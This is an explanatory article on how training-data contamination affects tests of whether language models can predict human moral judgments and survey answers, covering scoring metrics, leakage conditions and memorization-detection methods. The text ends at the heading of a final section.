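# Training-data contamination in tests of whether AI models can predict human moral judgments and survey answers

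## How predictions of human judgment are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text; ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Since the early 2020s, psychologists, political scientists and pollsters have used them to predict how people will answer a question, such as how wrong an average person finds it to steal a parking space, or what share of the public supports a policy. To check the predictions, researchers usually compare them with answers people have already given. The two often agree closely. However, many of the questions, and some of the human answers, were online before developers gathered the models' training text, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Researchers call it contamination when the training text contained the test items, people's answers to them, or reports of those answers, and this raised the model's score.

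Developers train a language model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The finished model writes by repeatedly picking a next word according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compare this to rolling a die with billions of sides, each bearing a possible next word, with likelier words on more sides. Developers usually then train the model further on instructions and on people's ratings of its replies, which makes its output read like an answer. To get a moral rating, a researcher writes a prompt containing the situation and the scale, and takes the number that the model produces next.

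A model's training cutoff is the date, as documented by its developer, after which no text entered its training data. For text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3.5 series, OpenAI gave June 2021. A reply on Microsoft's support site quotes a less precise statement, that the whole series learned from text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. These dates are approximate. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the RedPajama models best fitted Wikipedia as it stood in 2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023.

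### What a test contains

The items in a test are usually survey questions or vignettes, which are short written situations for people to judge. Researchers put each item to a sample of people and summarize their answers, and the model has to predict that summary. *Impression formation stimuli* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2022) presents a typical set of 160 one-sentence descriptions of behavior, rated by 400 people in the United States. Each person rated 40 sentences on several scales, so every sentence received 100 ratings. The moral scale ran from −4 (very morally bad) to 4 (very morally good). Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor averaged −2.08, and sneezing loudly in an important meeting averaged −0.11. The published table lists each sentence beside its mean, so any person or program that reads it gets the question and answer together.

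For surveys, the target is more often the whole distribution of answers. The essay *How are those AI participants doing anyway* describes one such benchmark, OpinionQA, in which Santurkar and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's answers to opinion polls with the distributions among the US public and among 60 demographic groups.

The score also depends on whose judgments the model is predicting, so a model that matches an American online sample may do badly on a different sample. UMass Amherst (2026) describes research in which language models portrayed people outside the rich Western democracies as less morally concerned than they are.

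Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that most evaluations check whether a model matches human judgments on curated scenarios.

### The 464 scenarios

The debate over these scores intensified in 2023, when Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, compared text-davinci-003's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings. The correlation was .95, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings fall exactly on a rising straight line. Earlier work had found a correlation of .79 for older models, which only classified acts as immoral or not.

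They set aside 16 further scenarios from Mickelberg's set as examples. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, four examples drawn at random from the 16, and then the scenario to be rated. They also had ratings by subgroup for Mickelberg's sentences, and the correlation on these stayed above .93 for men, for women and for different age groups.

All 464 scenarios came from five published papers: Clifford and colleagues (2015), Cook and Kuhn (2021), Grizzard and colleagues (2021), Effron (2022), and Mickelberg and colleagues (2022). The two 2022 papers appeared after the model's documented training cutoff of June 2021, although preprints or data files may have gone online earlier. Mickelberg and colleagues adapted 66 of their 160 sentences from older studies, so the training data could have included a version of the wording without the ratings. The headline correlation pools scenarios from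 all five papers, including those published after the cutoff.

Dillion and colleagues ran what they called leakage checks to make sure that the model had not merely memorized the scenarios. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, they gave the model the opening of a scenario, let it write the rest, and compared the result with the original. The endings differed, so they concluded that there had been no leakage. However, they tested only whether the model had memorized the wording of the scenarios, not the ratings.

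Another explanation they suggested for the high score is that moral judgments depend heavily on features that are plain in the text, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim, which a language model may detect easily. If so, the model should also predict judgments of new scenarios with the same features. The errors they reported involved competing considerations, which fits this explanation fairly well. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

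The team called the result "just one anecdote" and recommended that data from language models should shift a researcher's beliefs only slightly. Kurt Gray, one of the paper's authors, was less cautious in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), where he wondered whether researchers still need to ask people when GPT gives the same answers. Several replies, including *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, warned against concluding from a correlation that researchers can stop asking people. The model is long obsolete, but researchers still score its successors in much the same way.

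### Correlation and error

Write h for people's mean rating of an item and m for the model's rating. The usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)²],

where the sums run over the items and a bar marks an average over all of them. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads, r stays the same if someone adds a constant to all the model's ratings or multiplies them all by a positive number. It measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall in step with people's, and is blind to whether they are the right size. Mean absolute error, the average of |m − h| over the items, picks up the size.

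The two can differ greatly. Suppose people rate six acts on the scale from −4 to 4, and two models predict the average ratings.

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a sister's diary aloud at dinner | −2.4 | −3.9 | −1.5 |
| Jumps the line at a bakery | −1.5 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| Leaves a shared kitchen untidy | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Holds a door for a stranger | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
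| Waters a neighbor's plants all summer | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Gives up a vacation to nurse a friend | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Model A's ratings have a correlation of .999 with people's, but every one is too extreme, by 0.93 points on average. Model B gives only two scores, one for bad acts and one for good. Its correlation is lower, at .90, but so is its average error, at 0.60. Which model is better depends on the use. A is nearly perfect for picking out the worst acts in a long list. Neither model accurately predicts how much worse people find the diary than the kitchen. The human difference is 1.8 points, while A's is 3.0 and B's is zero.

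Both faults appear in real data. Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier scenarios were among Dillion's five sources, led a 2025 study that compared ratings from two models, text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high. But the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also bunched their answers around a few scores. One model used nine distinct scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 distinct values.

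The bunching is probably the more serious fault. If a model stretches the scale evenly, a researcher who has human ratings for some of the situations can fit a straight line and use it to rescale the model's other scores. Rescaling cannot separate situations that the model scored the same, and with nine scores for 60 situations, each score covers more than six situations on average.

Schröder and colleagues collected new human ratings for 30 of Dillion's scenarios in their original wording, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed the same stretching. People rated copying a classmate's exam answers at −2.24, while the model rated it at −3.8. For the elevator door, the new human average was −2.36, close to the −2.08 from Mickelberg's raters, while the model's average was −3.47. The model was therefore not reproducing the published number, at least on that item. Contamination is still possible, because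 exposure could help a model put items in the right order without giving it the exact means.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports a similar exaggeration when models choose rather than rate. The models decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the study scored how strongly each attribute swayed the choice, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (always decisive). Versions of GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. Their preference for humans over animals exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.6 among people, and their preference for those obeying the law was 0.6, compared with 0.3. Fitness was the exception, as people slightly favored the physically fit and the models slightly favored the overweight.

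### The spread of answers

An average does not show how much people disagree. In Mickelberg and colleagues' table, taking the money from a lost wallet and refusing to replace a friend's broken vase have almost the same mean rating, −2.35 and −2.34. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around the mean, is 1.88 for the wallet and 1.29 for the vase. A model could predict both means and still miss that people disagree more about the wallet.

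To score a whole distribution, researchers need a measure of distance between two sets of percentages. The simplest is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share for each answer. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, bilingual students considered a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Of these students, 26.9% would push a man into its path, 34% would flip a switch and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. If that choice is treated as a distribution with 100% on one answer, its distance from the students' distribution is about 0.66. Choosing inaction would give the smallest distance possible for a single answer, 0.61.

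Total variation ignores the order of the answers, so on a rating scale it counts answering 6 in place of 7 as just as large a miss as answering 1. The earth mover's distance counts the 6 as a smaller miss. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. A model that always gives the same answer will do badly on either measure wherever people are divided. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* identifies this lack of variation as a large part of why the early models on OpinionQA represented the public poorly.

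### How high a score can go

The average answers from one sample of people would not exactly match those from a second sample. The human ceiling is the agreement between two separate groups of people on the same items, and it limits how well any predictor can be expected to score.

The published ratings allow a rough estimate of how closely two groups of raters would agree on Mickelberg's sentences. Individual moral ratings of a sentence often have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the mean of 100 ratings has a standard error of 1.3/√100, or 0.13. The 160 means cover nearly the whole scale, and a standard deviation of 2 points among them is a fair guess. The expected correlation between two groups of 100 is then 2²/(2² + 0.13²), which is above .99. For two groups of ten, it is .96. By this estimate, Dillion's .95 is close to the agreement between two small groups and somewhat below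 the agreement between two groups of 100. The wide range of acts raises all these correlations, because even crude judges will agree on most of the order when a set runs from pushing an amputee in front of a train to buying bread.

Researchers can also score a model by how many people's ratings must be averaged to match it. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* does this for ratings of how positive or negative a word is in context. GPT-4's rank correlation with published norms averaged .75, against .55 for a single person, and only the average of 11 people did better. On Pearson correlation, no number of people in the sample beat the model. GPT-4 may be very good at estimating averages, but the results could look the same if the published norms had been in its training text.

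### From judged cases to unjudged ones

The hope is that a researcher could write a new vignette, give it to a model and learn roughly what people would say without first collecting ratings. A high score on published items is evidence for this only if whatever produced the score would also work on the new vignette.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied to Dillion in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They argued that if a model gives a surprising answer to a vignette for which no human data exist, researchers cannot tell without collecting human responses whether people really judge that way or the model responded to an irrelevant detail in the prompt. They accepted that a model's answer can be weak evidence. If GPT-4 classes controlled forest burns as morally good, for example, it is slightly more likely that some people would too. They added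 that moral opinion changes, as American attitudes on LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while training data reflect a past period.

Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect a language model to generalize only to text that resembles its training text, not to new text that merely has a similar meaning. This is too strong as a general limit on language models, since current ones solve problems whose solutions are not in their training data. Researchers can test whether it holds for human judgments.

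Contamination matters because two different kinds of model could earn the same score on old items. One has learned regularities in how people judge, such as that they rate intentional harm to the vulnerable as worse than carelessness, and can apply them to new cases. The other was trained on the scenarios along with their ratings or discussions of them, and retained enough to rank them. A model that had learned from Mickelberg's table could place the elevator door item correctly and still be of little help in predicting how people would judge a sentence that nobody has rated.

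## What counts as contamination when the answer is a human opinion

Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor has a rating of −2.08, the average of what 100 Americans chose. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, this number can't be worked out from the question alone. Predicting it takes some knowledge of people, which a language model gets from what people have written, so having read about human opinion can't by itself count as contamination. The difficulty is separating text that helps a model predict answers to any question of this kind from text that helps only with the questions in the test.

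### Four things a model may have read

A model's training text may have included the elevator sentence alone, say in an appendix that lists a study's materials without the results, which is item exposure. It may have included the sentence beside its mean rating, as in Mickelberg and colleagues' published table, which is answer exposure. It may also have included a textbook or news story that reported the finding in words, for example that people judged the act almost as harshly as taking the money from a lost wallet. This is answer exposure too, though it gives only a rough position on the scale. The training text certainly included a lot of general writing about what people think, such as novels, advice columns and complaints about neighbors. A model can learn from these that people resent small cruelties, especially toward the old. A good predictor should use this knowledge, and it would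 be odd to call it contamination.

Computer scientists draw similar lines for tests with correct answers. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) credits Dodge and colleagues with distinguishing input contamination, where only the question is in the training text, from input-and-label contamination, where the answer is too. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes items leaked in their original wording from rewritten ones. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that gives a signal of the correct label for at least one test example. They exclude exposure to the questions alone and learning how to do the task from other data, although both can raise a score.

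Excluding bare questions from the definition of contamination is mostly reasonable for opinions too, because the text of a question usually contains little about how people answered it. An experiment on congressional bills illustrates the difference between having seen a text and knowing the outcome. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, and it completed 344 of them exactly. It also predicted whether a bill had passed the House with 91.2% accuracy, which they attribute to leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate, at 92.6%. GPT-4o had clearly seen many of the texts, but its accuracy is not evidence that it had retained the outcomes.

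Other results weakly support the same conclusion. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) tested the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The model correctly answered 56.9% of clean questions, 57.2% of questions whose text and answers were both online, and 45.6% of questions with only the text online. The groups contain different questions, so the lowest score may only reflect harder questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether models could recite the published Lithuanian wording of survey items. Several models invented plausible items that clearly differed from the real ones, and the paper concludes that the models' high-scoring answers did not come from the published wording.

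Exposure to test items can contaminate a test even without the ratings. For example, an appendix that groups its vignettes under "moral violations" and "neutral acts" reveals the sign of most ratings.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three models with two simple baselines that copied answers between questions with similar meanings, using a numerical measure of similarity. Each had to predict missing survey answers from about 20%, 50% or 80% of the known ones. The models generally matched people better than the baselines did, so they evidently used something more than the similarity of the questions. This could be general knowledge of what people think or exposure to the survey's results.

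### Four hard cases

The trolley problem is the most awkward case because textbooks print both the dilemma and the result. They typically report that most people would divert the trolley with a switch and that far fewer would push a man into its path. Reproducing this split is very weak evidence that a model can predict moral judgments. The model might also do badly on a new sample, such as the bilingual students mentioned earlier, most of whom did not choose the switch. But the same textbook page usually explains the result, for instance by saying that people object to using someone's body as a means. A model can apply that explanation to dilemmas nobody has tested, so a page that contaminates the trolley item can also improve the model's predictions elsewhere.

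If a blog post in the training data retells the elevator story in other words and gives the rating, the model has still been trained on the answer. Palavalli and colleagues count paraphrases as contamination, but developers' filters mostly miss them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for reworded versions of programming problems. They then tried the published filtering methods on the reworded versions they found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

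Training on last year's poll of the same question counts as answer exposure, but whether that is a problem depends on what the score is used to show. A model forecasting this year's result should use last year's, and the fair comparison is with a carry-forward baseline, which repeats the last published figure. But if a researcher cites the score as evidence that the model can predict answers to questions no pollster has asked, the old poll has contaminated the test.

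An essay might state the moral rule that a vignette illustrates, such as that harming someone on purpose is worse than harming them through carelessness. This is general writing, because it contains neither the item nor anyone's ratings, and the rule applies equally to vignettes outside the test. The case is less clear if the essayist retells the vignette as an example and adds that nearly everyone condemns the act. That remark reports the study's finding if it is based on the published study, but if it is the essayist's own impression, it is the kind of evidence about opinion that a well-read person would also use.

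### From the test to the cases of interest

The argument for trusting a model on new cases has two premises: the model predicted human answers accurately on a sample of test items, and the sample resembles the new cases in everything that affects the model's accuracy. If both are true, the model should be about equally accurate on the new cases.

What a model has read can undermine the premise that the test items resemble the new cases, but not the premise about the score, which the model really did earn. The resemblance is much weaker if the model has seen ratings for the test items and nobody has yet collected any for the new cases. Reports of findings have the same effect, mostly for famous results, so tests built from classic experiments suffer most. Item exposure weakens the resemblance only as far as familiar wording helps the model. General writing does not weaken it if people have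 written as much about the new cases as about the old ones. If they have written less, as with the views of a small community that seldom appears online, accuracy may drop, but not because of contamination.

Suppose a model names the majority answer on 90% of test items, and that it had seen the answers to half of them. It might be right on 99% of those and 81% of the rest:

0.90 = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.81.

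For a researcher with a new vignette, the accuracy that matters is 81%. More generally, if a share s of the items was seen, accuracy on the unseen items is

(overall accuracy − s × accuracy on seen items) / (1 − s).

With the same 90% overall and 99% on seen items, accuracy on unseen items is 87% if the model had seen a quarter of the items and only 54% if it had seen four fifths. In practice, s is rarely known. Nor can a researcher attribute the whole gap between seen and unseen items to memory, because widely reprinted items may also be the ones on which people's reactions are easiest to guess. The formula works for accuracy and mean absolute error, which are averages over items, but not for a correlation.

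Even the 81% could be too optimistic. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. It did not rise on a separate test of detective stories, but this comparison is weak because the model scored near chance on that test. When rewordings made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, a rate the researchers consider realistic, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on material that was only similar in topic produced almost no gain.

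If human ratings behave the same way, which may not be true, a model trained on some of Mickelberg's sentences would also get better at predicting ratings of the others, because it would have learned how those raters used that scale for one-sentence acts. That might not help it predict ratings of a page-long dilemma about a doctor and a dying patient.

### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues state precisely when a test score can represent performance on a wider population of cases. Their condition, "no training leakage", requires that an item's presence in the training data not be linked to its selection for the test in a way that correlates with the model's errors.

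For each item r in the population, let D be 1 if the researcher's test includes it and 0 if not. Let T be 1 if the training data include it, and let t be the value T actually took. The loss ℓ(h, m) measures how far the model's rating m is from people's rating h. The condition is

E[ Σ D · ( P(T = t | D = 1) / P(T = t) − 1 ) · ℓ(h, m) ] = 0,

where the sum runs over all items and E is the expected value. The expression in parentheses measures how much the news that a researcher picked this item should change our estimate of whether the model trained on it. If the news changes nothing, the expression is zero.

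In an invented example, the training data include 20% of all the vignettes in some population but 60% of those that end up in tests, because publication makes a vignette available to both researchers and developers. The expression is 0.6/0.2 − 1 = 2 for a vignette in the training data and 0.4/0.8 − 1 = −0.5 for any other. If the model's average error is 0.1 points on vignettes it trained on and 0.6 on the rest, the test shows an average error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30, while the average error in the population is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. The condition's left-hand side, per item tested, is 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.20, which matches the 0.20 points by which the test understates the model's average error.

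Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain the condition to behavioral scientists in a stricter and simpler form:

P(T = 1 and D = 1) = 0 for every scenario.

The strict condition is that no scenario that could enter the study appears in the training data. Ludwig and colleagues' version allows overlap that is unrelated to the model's errors. The strict condition is easier to check, at least for models with documented training data or for scenarios written after the training cutoff.

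Both versions define exposure by the text of the item, which fits human opinion imperfectly. Read literally, the strict version excludes a vignette that the model saw without any ratings, although seeing it probably does little harm. It also allows a vignette whose result the model learned from a textbook that never quotes the vignette. A researcher applying either version to moral judgments or polls should therefore count an item as leaked if the training text contained people's answers to it in any wording.

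### When leakage does no harm

The condition also holds if the researcher defines the full set of target cases and draws the test items from it at random. Random selection is independent of what a developer put into the training data, so the expression in parentheses is zero for every item. If the model has seen half the cases in the full set, it will have seen about half of those in the sample, and 90% accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the full set.

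Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did this with economic games. They started from a game in which two players each choose a number between 11 and 20 and receive that many points, with a bonus for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. By varying six features, including the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus, they defined 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They then had GPT-4o predict the choices, using instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning and had been tuned on earlier games. In the average game, GPT-4o with these instructions assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as it did without them, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium did. The confidence intervals for these comparisons apply to all 883,320 games. Most of the games were surely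 new to the model, but the intervals would hold even if some were not.

A moral psychologist could do something similar by crossing 10 relationships, 12 harms, 4 motives and 5 excuses into 2,400 vignettes and collecting ratings for a random 200. A model's accuracy on those 200 would estimate its accuracy on the 2,400 only. Dillion's 464 scenarios don't allow this kind of estimate, because nobody drew them at random from a list of the situations people might judge. For most uses no such list can exist, because many of the target vignettes haven't been written yet.

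### Why a clean test is still not enough

A model can pass a leak-free test with small errors and still mislead a researcher about people, because those errors may be correlated with what the researcher is studying. Suppose liberals rate burning a flag at −0.5 on average and conservatives at −2.5, a difference of 2 points. A model predicts −0.25 and −2.75. Each prediction is off by only a quarter of a point, and if the groups are equal in size, the model's overall average is exactly right. But the difference it predicts between the groups is 2.5 points, which is 25% too large.

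Hullman and colleagues therefore also require that replacing people's answers with the model's not change the averages used to calculate the result. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled items with 90% accuracy, but the estimate based on those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can seldom show that this requirement is met without collecting human answers, and Hullman and colleagues note that the simulation is no longer needed once those answers are collected.

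They recommend combining the two sources instead. In the simplest version, people rate a random subset of the vignettes, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error on that subset from its average over the full set. Suppose a model's ratings average −1.9 over 2,000 vignettes. On a random 100 of those, the model averages −2.0 and people average −1.6. The model's ratings are too harsh by 0.4 on average, so the corrected average for the full set is −1.5.

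Contamination can also spoil this correction. If the 100 ratings came from a published table that the model had read, the model might look too harsh by only 0.1, and the researcher would report −1.8. With fresh ratings the method is sound, but so far it has saved little work. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, and the result was about as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been.

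### How often researchers check

Few studies have tested models on answers that could not have been in their training data. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, reviewed 53 papers, published or posted by May 2025, that compared models with human data. Three tested whether models could predict novel data. In one of these, models did poorly at predicting what people would pay for new kinds of product, such as toothpaste in unusual flavors. Only one of the 53, a study of survey experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, also had people predict the same novel results, so that readers could tell whether the model did better than an informed guess. Hullman and colleagues cite one in 53 as a sign of how rarely researchers check for memorization, but three of the papers tested models on novel data. Anthis and colleagues found the papers largely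 through their own knowledge of a scattered field, so they may have missed some, but it seems unlikely that a much higher share of studies used novel data.

They also reported that they had not seen anyone preregister a model's predictions (put them on public record before collecting the human answers). Since then, Manning and Horton have preregistered their experiments, and *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of simulated survey respondents.

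The check has become harder with published material. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that newer models have trained on more recent studies and can search the web while answering. A model with web access can look up a published result that was never in its training data. Hewitt suggested that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

### Scores and rankings

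Contamination can raise every model's score without changing their ranking, as when five models have all seen the same half of a test and each gains nine points from it. The ranking changes only if some models gain more than others.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for such differences among 47 public models on four ability tests. They ranked the models on the original questions and again on paraphrases, which should be harder for a model that had merely memorized the originals. The two rankings correlated at .997, and no model moved more than three places. In only three of the 188 combinations of model and test, they found an unusual advantage on the original questions and confirmed it with a separate set of newly written questions.

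The method does detect contamination. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after allowing for the same gap in a clean model. Xiao and Cheng added one of the most heavily contaminated of these models to the ranking for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and it fell 17 places when they scored it on the paraphrases.

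The method cannot detect contamination that all the models share equally, so it gives no estimate of how inflated the 47 scores are. It was also applied only to questions with correct answers and to public models that are now old. The result probably carries over to human opinion when the models being compared were trained on much the same web pages. It is less reassuring when a new model is compared with one whose training ended before the study came out.

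Comparisons between models and people are more vulnerable to contamination, because human forecasters have usually not read the answers. Suppose people asked to guess the majority view are right on 85% of items, whether or not the results are online. The model from the earlier example would beat them on the full test, with 90%, but lose on the unseen half, with 81%.

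## Testing whether a model remembers the items or the results

To estimate a model's accuracy on unseen items, a researcher has to know which items it has seen, and developers rarely publish that. So researchers look for traces of exposure, either in text the model may have trained on or in its output. These tests differ in the access they need and in what they detect.

| Test | Access needed | What a positive result suggests |
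|---|---|---|
| Search the web for the item | A search engine | Developers could have collected the item, and perhaps its answer |
| Search the training text | The training data, which few developers release | The model trained on the item |
| Have the model complete an item or fill in a hidden part | Ordinary use of the model | The model retained the wording |
| Compare how predictable old and new texts are | The model's probability for each word | The model retained the wording |
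| Ask for the study's exact numbers | Ordinary use of the model | The model retained the answers |

### Searching for the item

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with nine questions from each of its 57 subjects. They entered the first 150 characters of each question into a search engine and kept the snippets from the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the snippets contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer, word for word. Of the 513 questions, 13.8% met both conditions, including six of the nine philosophy questions.

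The second condition separates answer exposure from item exposure. For Mickelberg's sentences, a researcher would search for the elevator sentence and require −2.08 to appear near it. This would probably miss many matches, because snippets seldom show the contents of a table or data file. A hit would show only that the page is online now, and the developer may never have collected it.

With an open model such as Olmo 3, a researcher can search the training data itself, which removes that doubt. An exact search still misses rewordings and textbook summaries of the result. Researchers also can't search the training data of the GPT models in Dillion's and Grizzard's studies, because OpenAI has not released it.

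### Supplying the missing part

Dillion and colleagues checked for leakage with a completion test, in which the model has to finish a truncated item. A model that reproduces a long, unusual sentence almost word for word has very likely seen it before. One-sentence vignettes are harder to test this way, because showing the model enough of the sentence to recognize it leaves little to complete.

*Plausible but Not Valid* used two versions of the test on 37 models. One asked for an item by its number in a named questionnaire, and the other showed an item and asked for the next. An answer counted as recalled if it differed from the published Lithuanian wording by no more than about 30% of its characters. The highest recall by any model was 4.7% of the items, and 22 models recalled none. Recall was almost uncorrelated with how closely a model's simulated answers matched the human data (rank correlation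 −0.04), but with so many models at zero, the test could hardly have detected a relationship. One model, GLM-5.1, produced English text consistent with the original of one questionnaire but could not give the Lithuanian, so some models may have known the questions in another language.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a recall test on moral material. It tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. When asked for that questionnaire's items by number, the models gave answers that were on average less similar in meaning to the real items than a general definition of the relevant foundation was (0.17 against 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception.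 It declined 97% of the requests, but the few answers it gave were nearly perfect, at 0.95, so a refusal is weak evidence about what a model has retained.

Han and colleagues also hid the most informative word in each item. On the moral questionnaire, the models supplied the missing word 35% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 81% of the time. Some of these words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so the average is hard to interpret, but GPT-5's lead over the other models suggests that it remembered many of the items. The models also identified which moral foundation each item measures almost without error. Han and colleagues treat this as memorization, but a careful reader who had never seen the questionnaire could probably do it too.

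Option guessing is meant to avoid such easy inferences. The researcher shows a multiple-choice question, says which option is correct, hides one of the wrong options and asks for its text. Knowing the subject shouldn't help much, because a wrong answer could be almost anything. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this with six models on their 513 questions. The models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time, and got at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. In a second task, they correctly filled in a word missing from the question 47.4% of the time. The paper's headline figure, 72.5%, is the share of questions that triggered a sign of memorization in at least one of the two tasks.

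That figure is almost certainly too high. It assumes that a model with no memory of the text would guess the missing word about 0.002% of the time, the rate for picking at random from the whole vocabulary. But context often makes the word obvious. A missing wrong option can be obvious too. In MMLU's Moral Scenarios, each question describes two acts and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so anyone who sees three of them can supply the fourth. Option guessing is no more useful for most polls, because their answers follow a familiar scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

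The same study had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions, about 17 of them from Moral Scenarios. In one version, which described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, the six models' average accuracy on the ethics questions fell by 19.8 percentage points, from about 62% to 42%. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models relied on familiar wording, and they note that the web search had flagged many philosophy questions. However, Moral Scenarios is a different subject, and it was not among the 15 with the most flagged questions. The paper also doesn't describe people checking that the reworded questions kept their answers, which in ethics can depend on a detail. If "I read my daughter's diary" becomes "I read the book in which a relative records her days", the act sounds more innocent. The paper also gives two different averages for the drop across all subjects, 7.0 and 11.5 points.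 With so few questions, the ethics result only justifies further study. A better test of moral vignettes would collect new human ratings for the reworded versions, as Schröder and colleagues did.

### Measuring how predictable the text is

A model can show signs of having seen a text even if it never recites it, because the text's words will surprise it less. For a text of n words, the total log probability is

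log P = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where each term is the log of the probability the model gives to a word after reading the words before it. Suppose a sentence has 12 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The total is −27.6. If the model instead recognizes the sentence after four words and gives each of the other eight a probability of 0.95, the total is −9.6. A plain sentence is easier to predict than an odd one whether or not the model has seen it, so the researcher needs a comparison text, newly written and matched in length, topic and style.

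*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) turned this into a score based on how quickly the running total levels off. A score below 1 suggests exposure. The paper tested a small early Llama model on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that websites and papers have reprinted for years. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The old puzzles averaged −0.40, while equivalent puzzles published after the model's training averaged 2.64.

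They then trained the model further on the new puzzles in three ways. Training it on both questions and answers raised accuracy, and the score detected the exposure. Training it on only the questions did not improve accuracy, though the score still detected the exposure. Training it to give the answers, without training it to predict the wording of the questions, raised accuracy, but the score did not detect the exposure.

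A model can have learned people's ratings of a vignette and still assign a low probability to the vignette's text. A model that fails to recite or recognize an item may therefore still have been trained on its ratings.

A researcher could measure the probability of the answer instead, but a model can assign high probability to an answer it hasn't memorized. Yax and colleagues give the example of a long string that repeats the digits 178. Most models will continue it correctly with near certainty, though that exact string was probably not in their training data. The same objection applies to asking a model the same question many times and treating near-identical answers as a sign of memory. This method would be especially misleading for moral ratings, since models' scores cluster anyway.

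All of these measurements except the repeated questioning require the model's word probabilities. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model, but many commercial services don't supply them for text in the prompt.

### Asking for the study and its numbers

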